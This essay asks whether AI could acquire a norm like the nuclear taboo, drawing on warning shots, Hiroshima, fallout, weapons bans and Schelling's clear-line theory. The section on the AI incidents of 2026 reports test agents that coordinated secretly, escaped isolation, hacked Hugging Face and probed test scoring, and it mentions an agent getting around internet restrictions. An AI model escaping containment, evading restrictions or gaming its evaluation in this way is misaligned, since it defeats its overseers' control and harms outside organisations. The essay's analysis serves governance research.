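In *International Control of Powerful Technology* (2021), Zaidi and Dafoe studied the attempts between 1943 and 1951 to bring nuclear technology under international control, and asked what carries over to AI. They think the episode is unusually instructive but list several ways in which it fits AI badly. The world had already seen nuclear weapons destroy cities, whereas future technologies may do no such visible harm before governments have to decide about them. It is also easier to see how a bomb might kill than to grasp the accident risks of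 AI, which are subtler, depend more on theory and can sound like fantasy.

The shock of 1945 did make governments consider proposals they would normally have dismissed. In March 1946, seven months after Hiroshima, an American government committee proposed that a United Nations authority own and run the world's uranium mines and the plants that make bomb material. Zaidi and Dafoe think the plan got a hearing because people feared the new weapon and because the war had shaken their faith in ordinary politics. But the negotiations with the Soviet Union had failed by the end of the year.

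The legal scholar Simon Chesterman takes a more hopeful lesson from the same history. In an extract from *We, the Robots?* (2021) published in Cosmos magazine, he proposes an international AI agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. Countries that lead in AI would share its benefits, and in return all members would promise not to build lethal autonomous weapons and would guard against an uncontrollable superintelligence. His proposal does not require a disaster first, but the nuclear bargain he wants to copy came after one. A sceptic could say that governments accepted inspections of their nuclear plants because they knew what the material could do to a city.

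Psychology also offers a reason to think that a norm needs an unmistakable event. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *There's no fire alarm for artificial general intelligence* (2017) describes a 1968 experiment in which Bibb Latané and John Darley asked students to fill in a questionnaire while smoke seeped into the room. In five of eight groups of three students, nobody reported the smoke, even when it was thick enough to make them cough. Students who were alone reacted 75 per cent of the time, but those sitting with two actors who pretended not to care reacted only 10 per cent of the time.

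Yudkowsky, who has long warned about superintelligence, thinks the students were afraid of looking foolish. Each looked calm while checking whether the others were worried, so each saw only calm people. A fire alarm solves this problem by creating *common knowledge*, meaning that everyone knows about the danger and knows that everyone else knows. It is weaker evidence of a fire than smoke under a door, but it makes leaving socially acceptable.

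Yudkowsky was writing about signs that artificial general intelligence is close, not about harms that might start a norm, but norms also depend on common knowledge. An engineer who refuses to work on a system because she thinks it is dangerous looks eccentric to colleagues who think it is harmless, but principled if they all remember the same disaster. Yudkowsky expected that people would always be able to dispute the signs from AI. For example, when DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the best human players at the board game Go, some people saw a sign of general progress, while others could answer that Go was easier than it had looked.

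Harmful events can be just as arguable. A *warning shot* is a harmful AI event, short of global disaster, that makes the danger visible. A comment on *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* quotes the writer Gwern, who concluded in reaction to the erratic behaviour of Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023 that a warning shot "is a conclusion, not a fact or observation". Someone has to interpret the event as a warning, and others can always call it a minor bug that engineers will fix.

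*What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction* argues that AI events need not be so ambiguous. For example, a model might take steps to subvert its security that make sense only if it is trying to escape. That would show both that the model was capable and that it had aims its developers did not want. It does not follow that anybody would catch the model in time.

### Whether a warning shot would change much

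Nate Soares (2022) is more pessimistic, and argues from the Covid-19 pandemic in *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much* that even a clear warning would probably achieve little. Soares, who then ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had told colleagues in early 2021 to do all they could to make governments act sensibly about biological risks, as practice for AI.

His test case was *gain-of-function research*, which makes a virus more infectious or more dangerous in order to study it. The pandemic had killed tens of millions of people and cost trillions of dollars. Gain-of-function research depends largely on public money and few people profit from it, so Soares expected it to be far easier to restrict than AI, where the commercial pressure is enormous and the argument that it is dangerous is more abstract. He reasoned that if governments would not restrict gain-of-function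 research even after the pandemic, they would not restrict AI. By 2022 he thought the campaign to restrict the research had achieved almost nothing.

He is not convinced by the reply that AI may go well with only small government interventions. Another reply is that the people giving good advice in 2021 were too junior to be heard and will be more senior when the next crisis comes. He has some sympathy with this but doubts that well-placed advisers make much difference.

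Readers of his essay pointed to cases where governments did act, including the response to the September 2001 attacks, the repair of computer systems before the year 2000 and the American programme to secure nuclear material in the former Soviet Union. One reader suggested that governments are more likely to act if the harm is sudden, if it threatens the decision-makers themselves and if someone has already worked out what to do. By these standards the pandemic was a poor test. It spread over months, and scientists still disagree about whether it began in a laboratory, so it was never clearly a warning about laboratory research, whereas everyone knew what had destroyed Hiroshima.

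Soares may also have judged too early. In May 2025 President Trump ordered a pause in federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research while officials wrote new rules. This was one country's policy, far short of the global ban Soares had in mind, and it came five years after the pandemic began, from an administration that favoured the theory that the virus came from a laboratory. But it fits a pattern in nuclear history, where the effects of a shock took years to appear and depended on who had taken up the cause in the meantime.

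### What Hiroshima did to opinion

Seeing a catastrophe was not enough to create a taboo among Americans in 1945. Most of them approved of the bombing, 86 per cent in early surveys, and Tannenwald puts the critics in October 1945 at about 19 per cent. Public protest came from pacifists, a few church leaders and some of the atomic scientists. President Truman first justified the bombing partly as repayment for Pearl Harbor. He did not argue that it had saved American lives until October, in a message to Congress.

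The death toll does not explain the taboo either. The firebombing of Tokyo killed at least as many people as the Hiroshima bomb killed immediately, but incendiary bombs never acquired a comparable stigma. American forces later used napalm, an incendiary, heavily in Korea and Vietnam.

The reaction was mild partly because much of what was new about the catastrophe was not yet visible. Reports of deaths from radiation sickness reached the United States slowly, and General Leslie Groves, who had directed the project to build the bomb, worked with the War Department to play them down. Tannenwald thinks they worried that people would start to compare radiation with poison gas. In Japan, the American occupation authorities censored writing about the bombings. In August 1946 the *New Yorker* devoted an entire issue to John Hersey's account of six people who had survived Hiroshima, which gave many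 Americans their first close view of the victims. The account moved its readers but did not start a mass movement. In October 1949 citizens of Hiroshima had to break occupation rules to hold the first open rally for abolishing the bomb.

On 10 August 1945, after seeing reports and photographs of the damage, Truman ordered a halt to further atomic bombing. He told his cabinet that the thought of wiping out another 100,000 people was too horrible. Tannenwald connects this experience with Truman's later decision to keep the bombs out of military hands. Hiroshima may therefore have shaped the taboo first through Truman's conscience, while most voters were untroubled.

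### Fallout

A weapons test set off mass protest nine years after Hiroshima. On 1 March 1954 the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb, code-named Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. It was about two and a half times as powerful as its designers had predicted. Radioactive ash fell on inhabited islands and on a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*, whose radio operator died that September.

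The Bravo test killed very few people compared with the bombs of 1945, but it changed who felt threatened. Americans could regard Hiroshima as something their side had done to an enemy in a finished war. Fallout drifted across borders in peacetime and got into milk, so a mother in Chicago or London could see her own children as possible victims. Governments could not blame an enemy for the fallout, since it came from their own tests. In the same years, polls showed Americans turning against first use.

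The test also drew attention to the survivors of 1945. Tens of millions of Japanese signed petitions against the hydrogen bomb, and in 1956 survivors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki formed a national organisation, Nihon Hidankyo, which for decades sent them around the world to tell their stories. It won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2024. American approval of the 1945 bombings also fell, though slowly. By 1994 it was slightly more than 50 per cent, and about 40 per cent of Americans were critical. Since the events themselves had not changed, the shift must have come from how people had learned to see them.

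The protesters had a demand that governments could meet, an end to testing, and it led to the moratorium of 1958 and the test ban of 1963. The campaign could also build on the disarmament talks at the United Nations and on the category of weapons of mass destruction. People had therefore begun building a norm before the Bravo test made millions of others care about it.

The next waves of support for the taboo came without new deaths. The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 was a near miss, but Tannenwald credits its shock with persuading both superpowers to set up rules and a direct line between their leaders. In 1981 and 1982, millions demonstrated in Europe and the United States against the Reagan administration's nuclear policies, in what she calls the largest antinuclear movement in history. They were reacting to missile deployments and to officials who seemed to think a nuclear war could be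 fought.

### Neither sufficient nor clearly necessary

The American surveys of 1945 are good evidence that a visible catastrophe is not enough to create a norm against using a weapon. Most people approved of the atomic bombings even after seeing, or at least reading about, the worst the bomb had done.

It is harder to say whether Hiroshima was necessary. Bravo frightened people partly because they already knew what a much smaller bomb had done to a city, so the protests of the 1950s do not show that fallout alone would have produced the taboo. There is no Cold War without Hiroshima to compare with ours, and Zaidi and Dafoe warn that the early nuclear years are in some respects a single observation. I differ from a sceptic mainly in thinking that, although the victims of 1945 gave the later movement its most persuasive speakers, it got going when people far from Japan began to fear for themselves.

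A visible catastrophe can also push governments away from restraint. Zaidi and Dafoe note that the use of the bomb sped up the Soviet project and restarted the British one, because it proved that such a weapon worked. *Warning shots risk in the age of epistemological collapse* cites the Soviet launch of Sputnik, the first satellite, in 1957 as an example of institutions responding to a shock after ignoring facts they already had, and notes that the budget of the US National Science Foundation had tripled by 1959. But Americans responded to Sputnik by racing harder. A frightening demonstration of what AI can do might likewise persuade a government that it must not fall behind.

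### Other weapons

Nuclear weapons are only one case, so it helps to compare them with other weapons and practices that states have tried to limit.

| Weapon or practice | Visible shock | When states agreed on limits | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poison gas | Gas attacks in the First World War, from 1915 | 1899, before the shock; 1925 and 1993, after it | The 1899 rule failed in 1915; armies mostly kept gas off the battlefields of the Second World War; Iraq and Syria have used it since |
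| Biological weapons | None that the wider public saw | 1925 and 1972 | Most states comply, but the Soviet Union secretly kept a large programme |
| Blinding lasers | None | 1995, before battlefield use | The ban has largely held |
| Submarine attacks on merchant ships | Sinkings in the First World War, including the liner *Lusitania* in 1915 | 1930 and 1936 | Limits collapsed in the Second World War |
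| Bombing of cities | Air raids on Chinese and Spanish cities in the 1930s | Informal restraint in 1939 | Restraint collapsed in 1940 |

The failed norms show most clearly that a shock does little when armies see a large advantage in carrying on. The sinking of the *Lusitania* killed nearly 1,200 people, many of them women and children, and newspapers around the world covered it. States wrote rules to prevent a repetition, but the main naval powers broke them in the next war because obeying them still put submarine crews in danger. The bombing of cities also went ahead, even though earlier attacks had famous victims and were loudly condemned.

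Poison gas only partly supports the sceptics. The 1925 protocol followed the horrors of the trenches, but European states had already renounced gas shells at The Hague in 1899, before anyone had a useful one. That promise did not prevent the attacks of 1915. Richard Price argues in *The Chemical Weapons Taboo* (1997), however, that because of it people saw gas as a forbidden weapon from the beginning, while they came to accept machine guns and high explosives, which killed far more soldiers. On his account, the early rule helped to shape how people understood the shock of the gas attacks.

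The nuclear taboo borrowed from the gas taboo, first as a hope in the Franck report and later through the campaign against fallout. A new technology may therefore not need its own catastrophe if people can connect it with an older one. For AI, that connection would be easiest to make where a system helps someone build a weapon that states already condemn, such as a germ weapon, and hardest for a danger with no precedent, such as a superintelligence that escapes control.

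The best evidence that a norm can come before a catastrophe is the ban on blinding lasers, which states adopted in 1995 before any mass blinding in war. Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018), excerpted in AI Safety Fundamentals' *Historical case studies of technology governance and international agreements*, explains why a pre-emptive ban can be easier than a later one. Armies do not yet depend on the weapon and are unsure how useful it will be, so they may prefer not to start a race for it. But they may not understand how terrible it is until they see it used.

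Blinding lasers were an easy case for several reasons. Everyone can imagine going blind, so campaigners did not need a catastrophe to make the injury vivid. Armies gave up little, because they could already kill or wound the same soldiers by other means. The ban covers only lasers specifically designed to cause permanent blindness, so armies could keep the lasers they used to measure distances and guide bombs. AI differs on most of these points. Its worst dangers are hard to picture, and companies and armies already rely on it. A narrow AI weapon that no army has yet adopted would be a closer match than AI in general.

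### The AI incidents of 2026

Until recently the argument about AI warning shots was hypothetical. In July 2026 AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had thought were isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 joined the attack. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its own models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests.

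This comes close to the kind of event that some writers had said would be convincing, since the agents left their test environment, coordinated and attacked a real company. But nobody died, and there was nothing to photograph. People can also still argue about it, much as Gwern predicted. The agents were taking part in a test of hacking ability, and METR found that they seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test was scored. Readers may disagree about whether this was a swarm of machines out of control or a badly contained security exercise with hacking programs.

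The companies reacted within weeks. OpenAI reported in *Path to Astra* (September 2026) that it had paused some of its training for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic said in August that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused its riskier training for several weeks. After an agent got around internet restrictions during a training run on 20 September, OpenAI announced a broader pause covering its most capable models, which it said would last until it was confident in additional safeguards.

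In the comments on Soares's essay in 2022, one reader suggested that a warning shot might make the leading laboratories slow down, perhaps for a couple of years, even if governments did nothing. Another reported a prediction market that gave a 7 per cent chance that a prominent event would make mainstream AI researchers take the risk more seriously by 2028. The pauses of 2026 make both ideas look more plausible than they did then, although the first pauses lasted weeks. OpenAI was also cautious because it was worried about the hacking abilities of its new model, GPT-6 Astra. It began releasing the model on 3 September, six days after it restarted the delayed training run.

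A pause that a company chooses and ends by itself is weak evidence of a norm. Under a norm, other companies would expect the pause, and a company that carried on would lose standing with them, its staff or its customers. The closest thing to a norm was a change in what executives were willing to say. By October, even leaders of the companies building the most advanced models were calling for a slowdown so that regulation could catch up, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026).

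In February 2026, a deadly strike hit a school in Minab, Iran, and some reports have tied it to an AI targeting system. That link is uncertain, because software might have proposed the building as a target, ranked it on a list that officers then approved, or had no part in the strike. An outdated map or a careless officer could have led to the same result, and the records that would settle the question are in military hands.

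Even a proven link might not do for AI what Hiroshima did for the bomb. Radiation sickness pointed only to a nuclear weapon, whereas a school destroyed by a missile looks the same whether a person or a program chose the target. People are likely to blame the government that fired the missile. No clear change of policy has followed the strike, and the United Nations talks on autonomous weapons were still deadlocked in September.

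### Opinion and policy after the incidents

Polls from the autumn of 2026 show that the public is worried about AI, but earlier polls did too. In the AP-NORC poll that the Los Angeles Times describes, 64 per cent of Americans said AI was developing too fast, 27 per cent said the pace was about right and 8 per cent said it was too slow. About eight in ten thought it very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control. Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023) describes a July 2023 survey in which 72 per cent of voters already preferred to slow AI down and 8 per cent to speed it up. The think tank behind that survey favours caution, but a 2025 poll in The Daily Beast's *Americans Want Companies to Pump the Brakes on AI* (2025) had a similar result, with 77 per cent wanting companies to get AI right even if progress was slower.

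The poll questions differ too much to measure a change precisely, but there is no sign of a jump after July. Fear of hacking might be an exception. In an ABC News, Washington Post and Ipsos poll described in The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, 73 per cent saw a high risk that AI would hack secure computer systems, while 33 per cent saw a high risk of human extinction. The summer's news may have raised the first figure, but it's impossible to tell by how much without an earlier poll that used the same question.

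This is nearly the reverse of 1945, when a catastrophe had happened and most Americans approved of it. AI has had no comparable catastrophe, yet most Americans are uneasy about it. The sceptics are therefore wrong if they mean that the public cannot become wary without one. But wariness is much weaker than a taboo. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), reporting on a mid-September survey of 2,051 adults, found that very few wanted to stop AI altogether, because most thought the United States needed it to compete and had to develop it faster than China. In the ABC poll, 57 per cent called AI bad for society, but half said it was good for them personally. Few people in the 1950s saw that kind of personal benefit in the hydrogen bomb.

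Government policy in the United States has changed less than company policy. President Trump has resisted a slowdown for fear that China would gain an advantage, and he has called warnings about AI a "hoax". In September he met technology leaders at the White House and said they had signed a "constitution" to police themselves. Two-thirds of Americans disapproved of his handling of AI in the AP-NORC poll. Eisenhower also disliked public opinion on nuclear weapons, and he gave way only after years of organised pressure at home and from allies. A few months are therefore too short to show whether the incidents will matter.

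Warning shots may matter more if somebody has prepared for the next one. *Preparing for a warning shot* argues that early writers on AI safety were too quick to assume there would be none, and that almost nobody is working out what to do when one comes. Nuclear history supports preparing in advance. After the Bravo test spread fallout in 1954, frightened people could join a campaign with a short demand, to end the tests, and other governments could detect atmospheric tests themselves. After July 2026, people frightened by AI could choose among calls for a slower pace, outside evaluators and new laws, but most of those calls didn't specify what a company would have to stop doing.

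## Whether AI offers a clear line between allowed and forbidden

People can keep a norm only if they know what it forbids. Anyone can understand "no nuclear weapons", and Thomas Schelling thought this simplicity was a large part of why the limit held. Critics of the nuclear comparison say that AI has no equally clear line, so it would be unclear what to stigmatize.

### Why the nuclear line is at zero

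Schelling (1980) argued in *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, that limits in war depend less on what a weapon does to its target than on what each side expects of the other. A distinction can therefore matter even if it is only "psychic, perceptual, legalistic, or symbolic". Engineers had by then developed nuclear weapons small enough for ground troops and air combat. Schelling was replying to people who argued that a small, accurate nuclear weapon was just another kind of artillery, and he largely accepted their technical point.

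Armies observe other limits of this kind. During the Korean War the United States did not bomb airbases in China, on the understanding that Chinese bombing raids started from North Korea. Schelling (2005) recalls in his Nobel lecture, *An Astonishing Sixty Years*, that Chinese aircraft from Manchuria kept to the rule by touching their wheels down on North Korean airstrips on the way to their targets. The land was much the same on both sides of the Yalu River, the border, but if American troops had crossed it, neither side could have pointed to another obvious place for them to stop.

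Nuclear weapons pose the same problem, because their sizes, targets and means of delivery vary almost continuously. In *Arms and Influence* (1966), excerpted in Isegoria's *A restrained war involves some degree of collaboration between adversaries* (2026), Schelling asks why a side that may use ten nuclear weapons should not use eleven, or twenty. A side that may destroy one especially important bridge will soon find a second target that seems nearly as important. Enemies who cannot negotiate must show each other their limits through their actions, which leaves "little room for fine print".

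Suppose that countries A and B are fighting over an island and have cut off all contact. Each would rather lose the island than fight an all-out nuclear war. A is losing, so it sinks one of B's ships with a one-kiloton nuclear weapon. A's leaders intend to use only small weapons and only at sea. B's leaders see a single explosion, which fits that limit but also fits "only warships" or "only in an emergency". They guess that the rule is "only at sea" and hit A's fleet with a 20-kiloton weapon, believing that they have matched A's restraint. A's leaders see a weapon 20 times as powerful as theirs and conclude that B has rejected their limit, so they bomb the airfield that B's aircraft came from. They consider this a moderate response, but B's leaders see it as escalation.

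If A had used no nuclear weapons, B would not have had to guess A's private rule. Both sides could have seen that the rule of "none" still held, and a nuclear explosion of any size would have shown that it no longer did.

Schelling proposed a game to test the idea. Several people separately write down a limit on the use of nuclear weapons, in as much detail as they like, and win a prize if they all write the same one. He predicted that people who chose simple, all-or-nothing limits would match each other, while people who chose any other limit would match few others or none.

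Two players are more likely to choose the same limit if one stands out. In an invented example with twenty plausible limits, players who choose at random match 5 per cent of the time. If "none at all" stands out enough that each has an 80 per cent chance of choosing it, both choose it 64 per cent of the time (0.8 × 0.8), even if each privately prefers a different limit. Schelling did not claim that the game proves which limits would survive a war.

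This is why even a nuclear depth charge far out at sea would cross the line. In his lecture, Schelling compares the reasoning to a recovering alcoholic's refusal of "one little drink", since there is no natural stopping place after the first. He also expected a first use to weaken restraint in later wars, because a country that had ignored the distinction once could hardly rely on its enemies to respect it the next time.

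However, Schelling did not always advise leaders to stay behind the line. Gavin (2026), in *Strategic Stability and Its Limits*, discusses a memo by Schelling that President Kennedy read in July 1961, during the crisis over West Berlin. Schelling advised that if the United States used nuclear weapons, it should use them to frighten Soviet leaders rather than to win the battle. Paul Nitze, a senior defence official, saw that if the Americans used three weapons, the Soviets might use six and the Americans twelve, until somebody launched a full first strike.

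The memo is partly consistent with Schelling's theory, since a single explosion is a strong signal only if everyone recognises the line it crosses. But the war would then stop only if both sides found a new limit, which is hard according to his theory. Nobody knows whether Nitze was right, because no war since has tested his prediction. The claim that small nuclear attacks would lead to large ones is plausible but unproven, and fear of that outcome may restrain leaders even if the claim is wrong.

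### The objection that AI has no such line

In 2022 Scharre and Lamberth wrote that "no AI" lacks the clarity of "no gas", because people disagree about what counts as AI. Two officials who played Schelling's game with military AI might both write "no AI" and still forbid different things. One might ban only weapons that learn from data, while the other also banned software that plans supply routes. Officials who wrote "no nuclear weapons" would have meant the same bombs. A nineteenth-century promise of "no industrialization" in war would have raised similar disputes, such as whether an army could send its troops by civilian railway.

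AI has become harder to separate from ordinary life since November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and it reached 100 million users within months. Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, point out that a country can run nuclear power stations without enriching uranium to bomb grade or extracting plutonium, so other countries can treat those activities as warning signs. They find no comparable "mode" that separates peaceful AI from harmful AI. A system that helps chemists find new drugs could also help a terrorist make a nerve agent. Most AI developers are private companies, which produced 51 notable machine learning models in 2023, while governments produced two.

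It is also hard for outsiders to see what AI is doing. Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, notes that nuclear controls track physical things and events, such as bomb material, missiles and test explosions. The end products of AI development are digital, mainly code and model weights (the numbers a model learns in training).

AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) objects that AI's strategic value is "continuous, not binary". Even a crude nuclear weapon transforms a country's position, whereas the value of AI rises gradually with its performance. This objection may weaken Schelling's argument less than it seems to, because he was writing about using weapons rather than owning them, and he recognized that nuclear weapons also come in nearly every size. A line can hold on a continuous scale if something marks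 one end of it, as the nuclear reaction does for nuclear weapons, but nobody has found a similar mark inside AI technology.

Everyday use of AI is a more serious problem. Schelling thought that people do not ban bows and arrows, which also kill and maim, because everyone expects armies to use them whenever it is convenient. People already expect the same of AI for most purposes. A nuclear attack would end decades of non-use, but an army that uses AI to sort photographs one year and rank targets the next would not be ending any similar period of restraint.

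Writers on AI safety have tried to draw lines at dangerous abilities instead, often called "red lines". *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) traces the idea partly to the bans on chemical weapons, biological weapons and landmines, but finds that the definitions are still largely qualitative or based on what a system can do. For example, a red line might forbid any model that could help a beginner make a biological weapon. Competent testers could disagree about whether a model had crossed that line, and their answer could change when somebody found a better way to prompt the model.

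Klyman and Piliero would rather limit what states do than what technology they have. The Outer Space Treaty lets states build powerful rockets but bars them from stationing nuclear weapons in space. In 2015 the American and Chinese presidents pledged not to steal intellectual property through cyberattacks. That pledge didn't require a definition of a hacking program, although a victim still had to work out who had stolen what. History gives some support to this approach. Scharre and Lamberth point out that early limits on submarines and aircraft failed, but not because states couldn't define a submarine. The difficulty of defining AI therefore rules out "no AI" as a line, but it doesn't rule out a line around a particular use.

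### Three candidate lines

To work as the nuclear line does, a line for AI would have to be simple enough for rivals to settle on and visible enough for them to notice a breach. It would also have to be stable, meaning that small exceptions did not easily lead to larger ones. The table compares three candidates with the nuclear line.

| Line | Clear violation | Doubtful case | Who could see a violation |
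|---|---|---|---|
| No state uses a nuclear weapon in war | A nuclear attack of any size | A demonstration explosion over empty ocean | Nearly everyone, within hours |
| A human decides on any nuclear launch | Software launches a missile without any person's order | An officer has two minutes to approve a launch that software recommends | People inside the command system, and perhaps foreign spies |
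| No weapon chooses human targets by itself | A drone finds and kills a person whom no operator selected | An operator tells a drone to attack anyone carrying a gun in a certain field | The army that sent the drone, and sometimes investigators who recover it |
| No one builds superintelligence | A developer completes a system that far exceeds people at nearly all intellectual tasks | A developer completes a system that exceeds people at most scientific research but not at other work | The developer's staff, and outside testers if it admits them |

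#### A human decides on any nuclear launch

The line between a person and a machine is the simplest of the three for AI. It marks a difference in kind, like the line between two nationalities, and two governments could both arrive at it without discussing it. Several nuclear-armed states have already endorsed it.

A rule that a human must make the final decision would still let AI do almost everything before it. AI could analyse the satellite data, judge whether an attack had begun and recommend a reply. In 1983 Stanislav Petrov doubted his warning system. An officer who saw only a confident assessment and a request for approval would have less reason for doubt, but a human would still formally decide. A stricter rule could require that the person have enough time and independent information to refuse. It would protect people better, but governments would have to agree on how much of each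 was enough.

Other states would find it very hard to detect a violation, because AI's role in nuclear command is hidden from them and a missile looks the same whether a human or an AI ordered its launch.

The line may still be fairly stable, because secret violations offer limited rewards. Leaders usually want to control their own nuclear weapons. A government might automate retaliation in case an enemy killed its leaders, but this would deter the enemy only if the enemy knew about it, so the government would have a reason to reveal the violation. The greater danger is a government that secretly automates to gain speed, because it fears losing its missiles before anyone can give an order. Rivals who suspected this might do the same, and their suspicion would be hard to disprove.

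#### No weapon chooses human targets by itself

Most people can understand a rule that a machine should not decide whom to kill. The rule also lets armies use automatic defences against incoming missiles, which makes it easier to accept. But "decide" is a vague word. An operator can give a drone one person to follow, a description to match or a whole area to clear, and each leaves more for the software to decide than the one before. A government that wanted to set a limit on this scale would face Schelling's question of why a limit should be ten weapons rather than eleven.

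Treaty drafters have dealt with similar problems. Scharre and Lamberth note that the bans on landmines and cluster munitions appear total, but their definitions contain complicated exceptions. This keeps the moral message simple, but detailed definitions create loopholes. The 1899 ban on gas shells, for example, did not cover the canisters from which Germany released gas in the First World War. For new weapons, Scharre and Lamberth think rules about a weapon's purpose are more likely to succeed than rules about its technical details, which may soon be out of date.

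People attacked by a drone would not know whether a distant pilot was controlling it. If it kept pursuing them after they jammed its radio link, they might suspect that software had taken over, but an operator could have selected the target before the signal failed. Investigators who recovered the drone might learn that its software could select targets, but not whether it had done so in that attack.

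A wider ban on all small armed drones would be a more visible line. Several Cold War treaties set a precedent by limiting whole classes of missile, because checking for a missile was easier than checking whether it carried a nuclear warhead.

The biggest weakness of a line against autonomous attacks is that an army could cross it gradually. Jamming gives the army a good reason to let a drone finish an attack on its own. The army might then let the drone find another target if the first escapes, and later let it search for targets from the start. Each change is a small software update, so no enemy could say on which day the army crossed the line. An army could not begin using nuclear weapons gradually in this way.

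#### No one builds superintelligence

"No superintelligence" is as short a rule as "no gas", but AI Frontiers calls superintelligence "an ambiguous and unproven concept". AI Frontiers does concede that superintelligence might have a binary effect by giving its creator a lasting advantage. But a developer could show that a system was superintelligent only by building and testing it, and the ban would have failed by then.

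A useful ban would therefore have to forbid some earlier step. Proposals include limiting the computing power developers may use for training, and halting once AI systems can do AI research by themselves. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), an interview study, found researchers divided over such lines. Their main worry was that a precise threshold, such as a test score, would stop matching the danger it was meant to catch. One participant said, "The more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the risk. Others feared that a line drawn too early would block useful work. Even self-improvement is hard to define, since ordinary software already helps make AI programs run faster.

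Another participant called red lines "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy". Schelling's argument gives this view some support, because a crude limit that both sides can recognise may work better than an accurate one that only experts can apply. The nuclear line is also crude, since it forbids a small nuclear mine in an empty mountain pass but does not forbid burning a city with ordinary bombs. However, zero is the most cautious limit on nuclear use, so a weapon that stays within it cannot start a nuclear escalation. A threshold for AI could be too strict, but it could also be too loose, because a developer might reach the dangerous ability it is meant to prevent while staying under it.

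Rivals could see large data centres but not what the models inside could do. If they relied on the threats of sabotage that *Superintelligence Strategy* describes, they could misread each other as A and B did over the island. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that such threats can slow development only if the main players share certain beliefs, in particular that AI beyond some point is extremely dangerous or would give its owner a decisive strategic advantage. It also predicts that the restraint would be temporary, because hardware and algorithms keep improving. A threshold that identifies dangerous systems this year may therefore miss them three years from now.

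### Whether people could make a line

Defenders of the comparison can reply, as Tannenwald does, that people made the nuclear line too. In 1954 the Eisenhower administration, still trying to erase it, told its NATO allies that nuclear weapons "must now be treated as in fact having become conventional". That year the French garrison at Dien Bien Phu, in Vietnam, was under siege. The former national security adviser McGeorge Bundy later suggested that Secretary of State Dulles and Admiral Arthur Radford wanted to use atomic bombs there partly to make such use internationally acceptable. In 1964 President Johnson said, "There is no such thing as a conventional nuclear weapon." Officials and the public had come to see the weapons differently, although engineers had not made them any more distinctive.

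Schelling said in 1960 that governments could strengthen the distinction between nuclear and conventional weapons or wear it down. He thought that suspending nuclear tests would probably strengthen it, and in his lecture he says that military spending did so too. NATO built up expensive conventional forces in the 1960s. The Soviet Union officially denied that a war in Europe could stay non-nuclear, but it bought aircraft that could drop conventional bombs, a capability that would have been useless in a nuclear war. Schelling regards this spending as arms control without a treaty.

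This is a good answer to anyone who thinks a technology must come with an obvious moral line before people can form a norm around it. It is a weaker answer to the critics of 2022 to 2026, because people had to make the nuclear line important but did not have to invent it. Dulles called the distinction between nuclear and conventional weapons false, but he could tell which bombs were nuclear. Campaigners against some kinds of AI would have to persuade people that a line matters while still arguing about where it is.

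The nuclear line also gained strength from restraint. Johnson spoke of "19 peril-filled years" in which no country had used the bomb, and Schelling took him to mean that leaders had resisted temptation. The rule against letting a computer launch nuclear missiles on its own has a similar record, since no state is publicly known to have done so. Outsiders cannot be sure that armies have held back from using weapons that choose human targets. Nobody is known to have built a superintelligence, but that isn't evidence of restraint if developers don't know how to build one.

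## Whether a norm against use can become a norm against building

The nuclear taboo restrained the use of a weapon that governments went on building by the tens of thousands. Tannenwald calls the growing rejection of nuclear use a "counterevolution" to the arms race. She also thinks the taboo helped make deterrence stable, so it may have made large arsenals easier to live with.

Many people who fear advanced AI want a norm against building it, because they are afraid of what could happen once it exists, whatever its creator intends. The 2025 public call to prohibit superintelligence is also about building it. A norm modelled on the nuclear taboo, which is against use, would leave that danger in place unless it could grow into a norm against building.

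### Built but not used

A nuclear warhead is valuable mainly as a threat, so a government can leave it in its silo for decades and still get most of what it paid for. A trained AI model is only a very large file of numbers. Until someone runs it, it is harmless but also worth almost nothing to its owner. A company that has spent billions on training a model therefore has a strong reason to use it.

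Developers have to run a model to find out whether it is dangerous. In *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project* (2023), Rick Korzekwa of AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI may develop, points out that the line between testing and deployment is unclear, and that developers might get a long way towards dangerous systems while deploying very little. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were taking part in a test, not working for a customer.

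The two technologies also differ in how many failures the world could survive. Someone who worries about nuclear waste probably thinks two power stations are about twice as bad as one, but Korzekwa notes that a single powerful AI system might put the whole world at risk. If so, he argues, norms and regulations as strong as those for nuclear power would not be enough. The effort to limit the spread of nuclear weapons counts as a success even though nine states have them, but an effort to prevent superintelligence might count as a failure if nine developers ended up with one.

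This objection is weaker for other dangers. A propaganda system does its harm when somebody uses it on an audience, and an autonomous weapon when an army deploys it, so a norm against use could cover most of the harm. Developers could also reply that they will learn to test dangerous models in sealed facilities. That may be possible, but OpenAI wrongly believed it had isolated the agents in its July test from one another.

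### The bargain over who may build the bomb

The Non-Proliferation Treaty is the closest nuclear precedent for a norm against building. Members that promise not to acquire the bomb also accept safeguards, meaning inspections and accounting of the nuclear material in their reactors, and in return they get access to civilian nuclear technology. Article VI commits the nuclear states to negotiate disarmament. The members made the treaty permanent in 1995, but any of them can leave with three months' notice if it decides its supreme national interest requires this.

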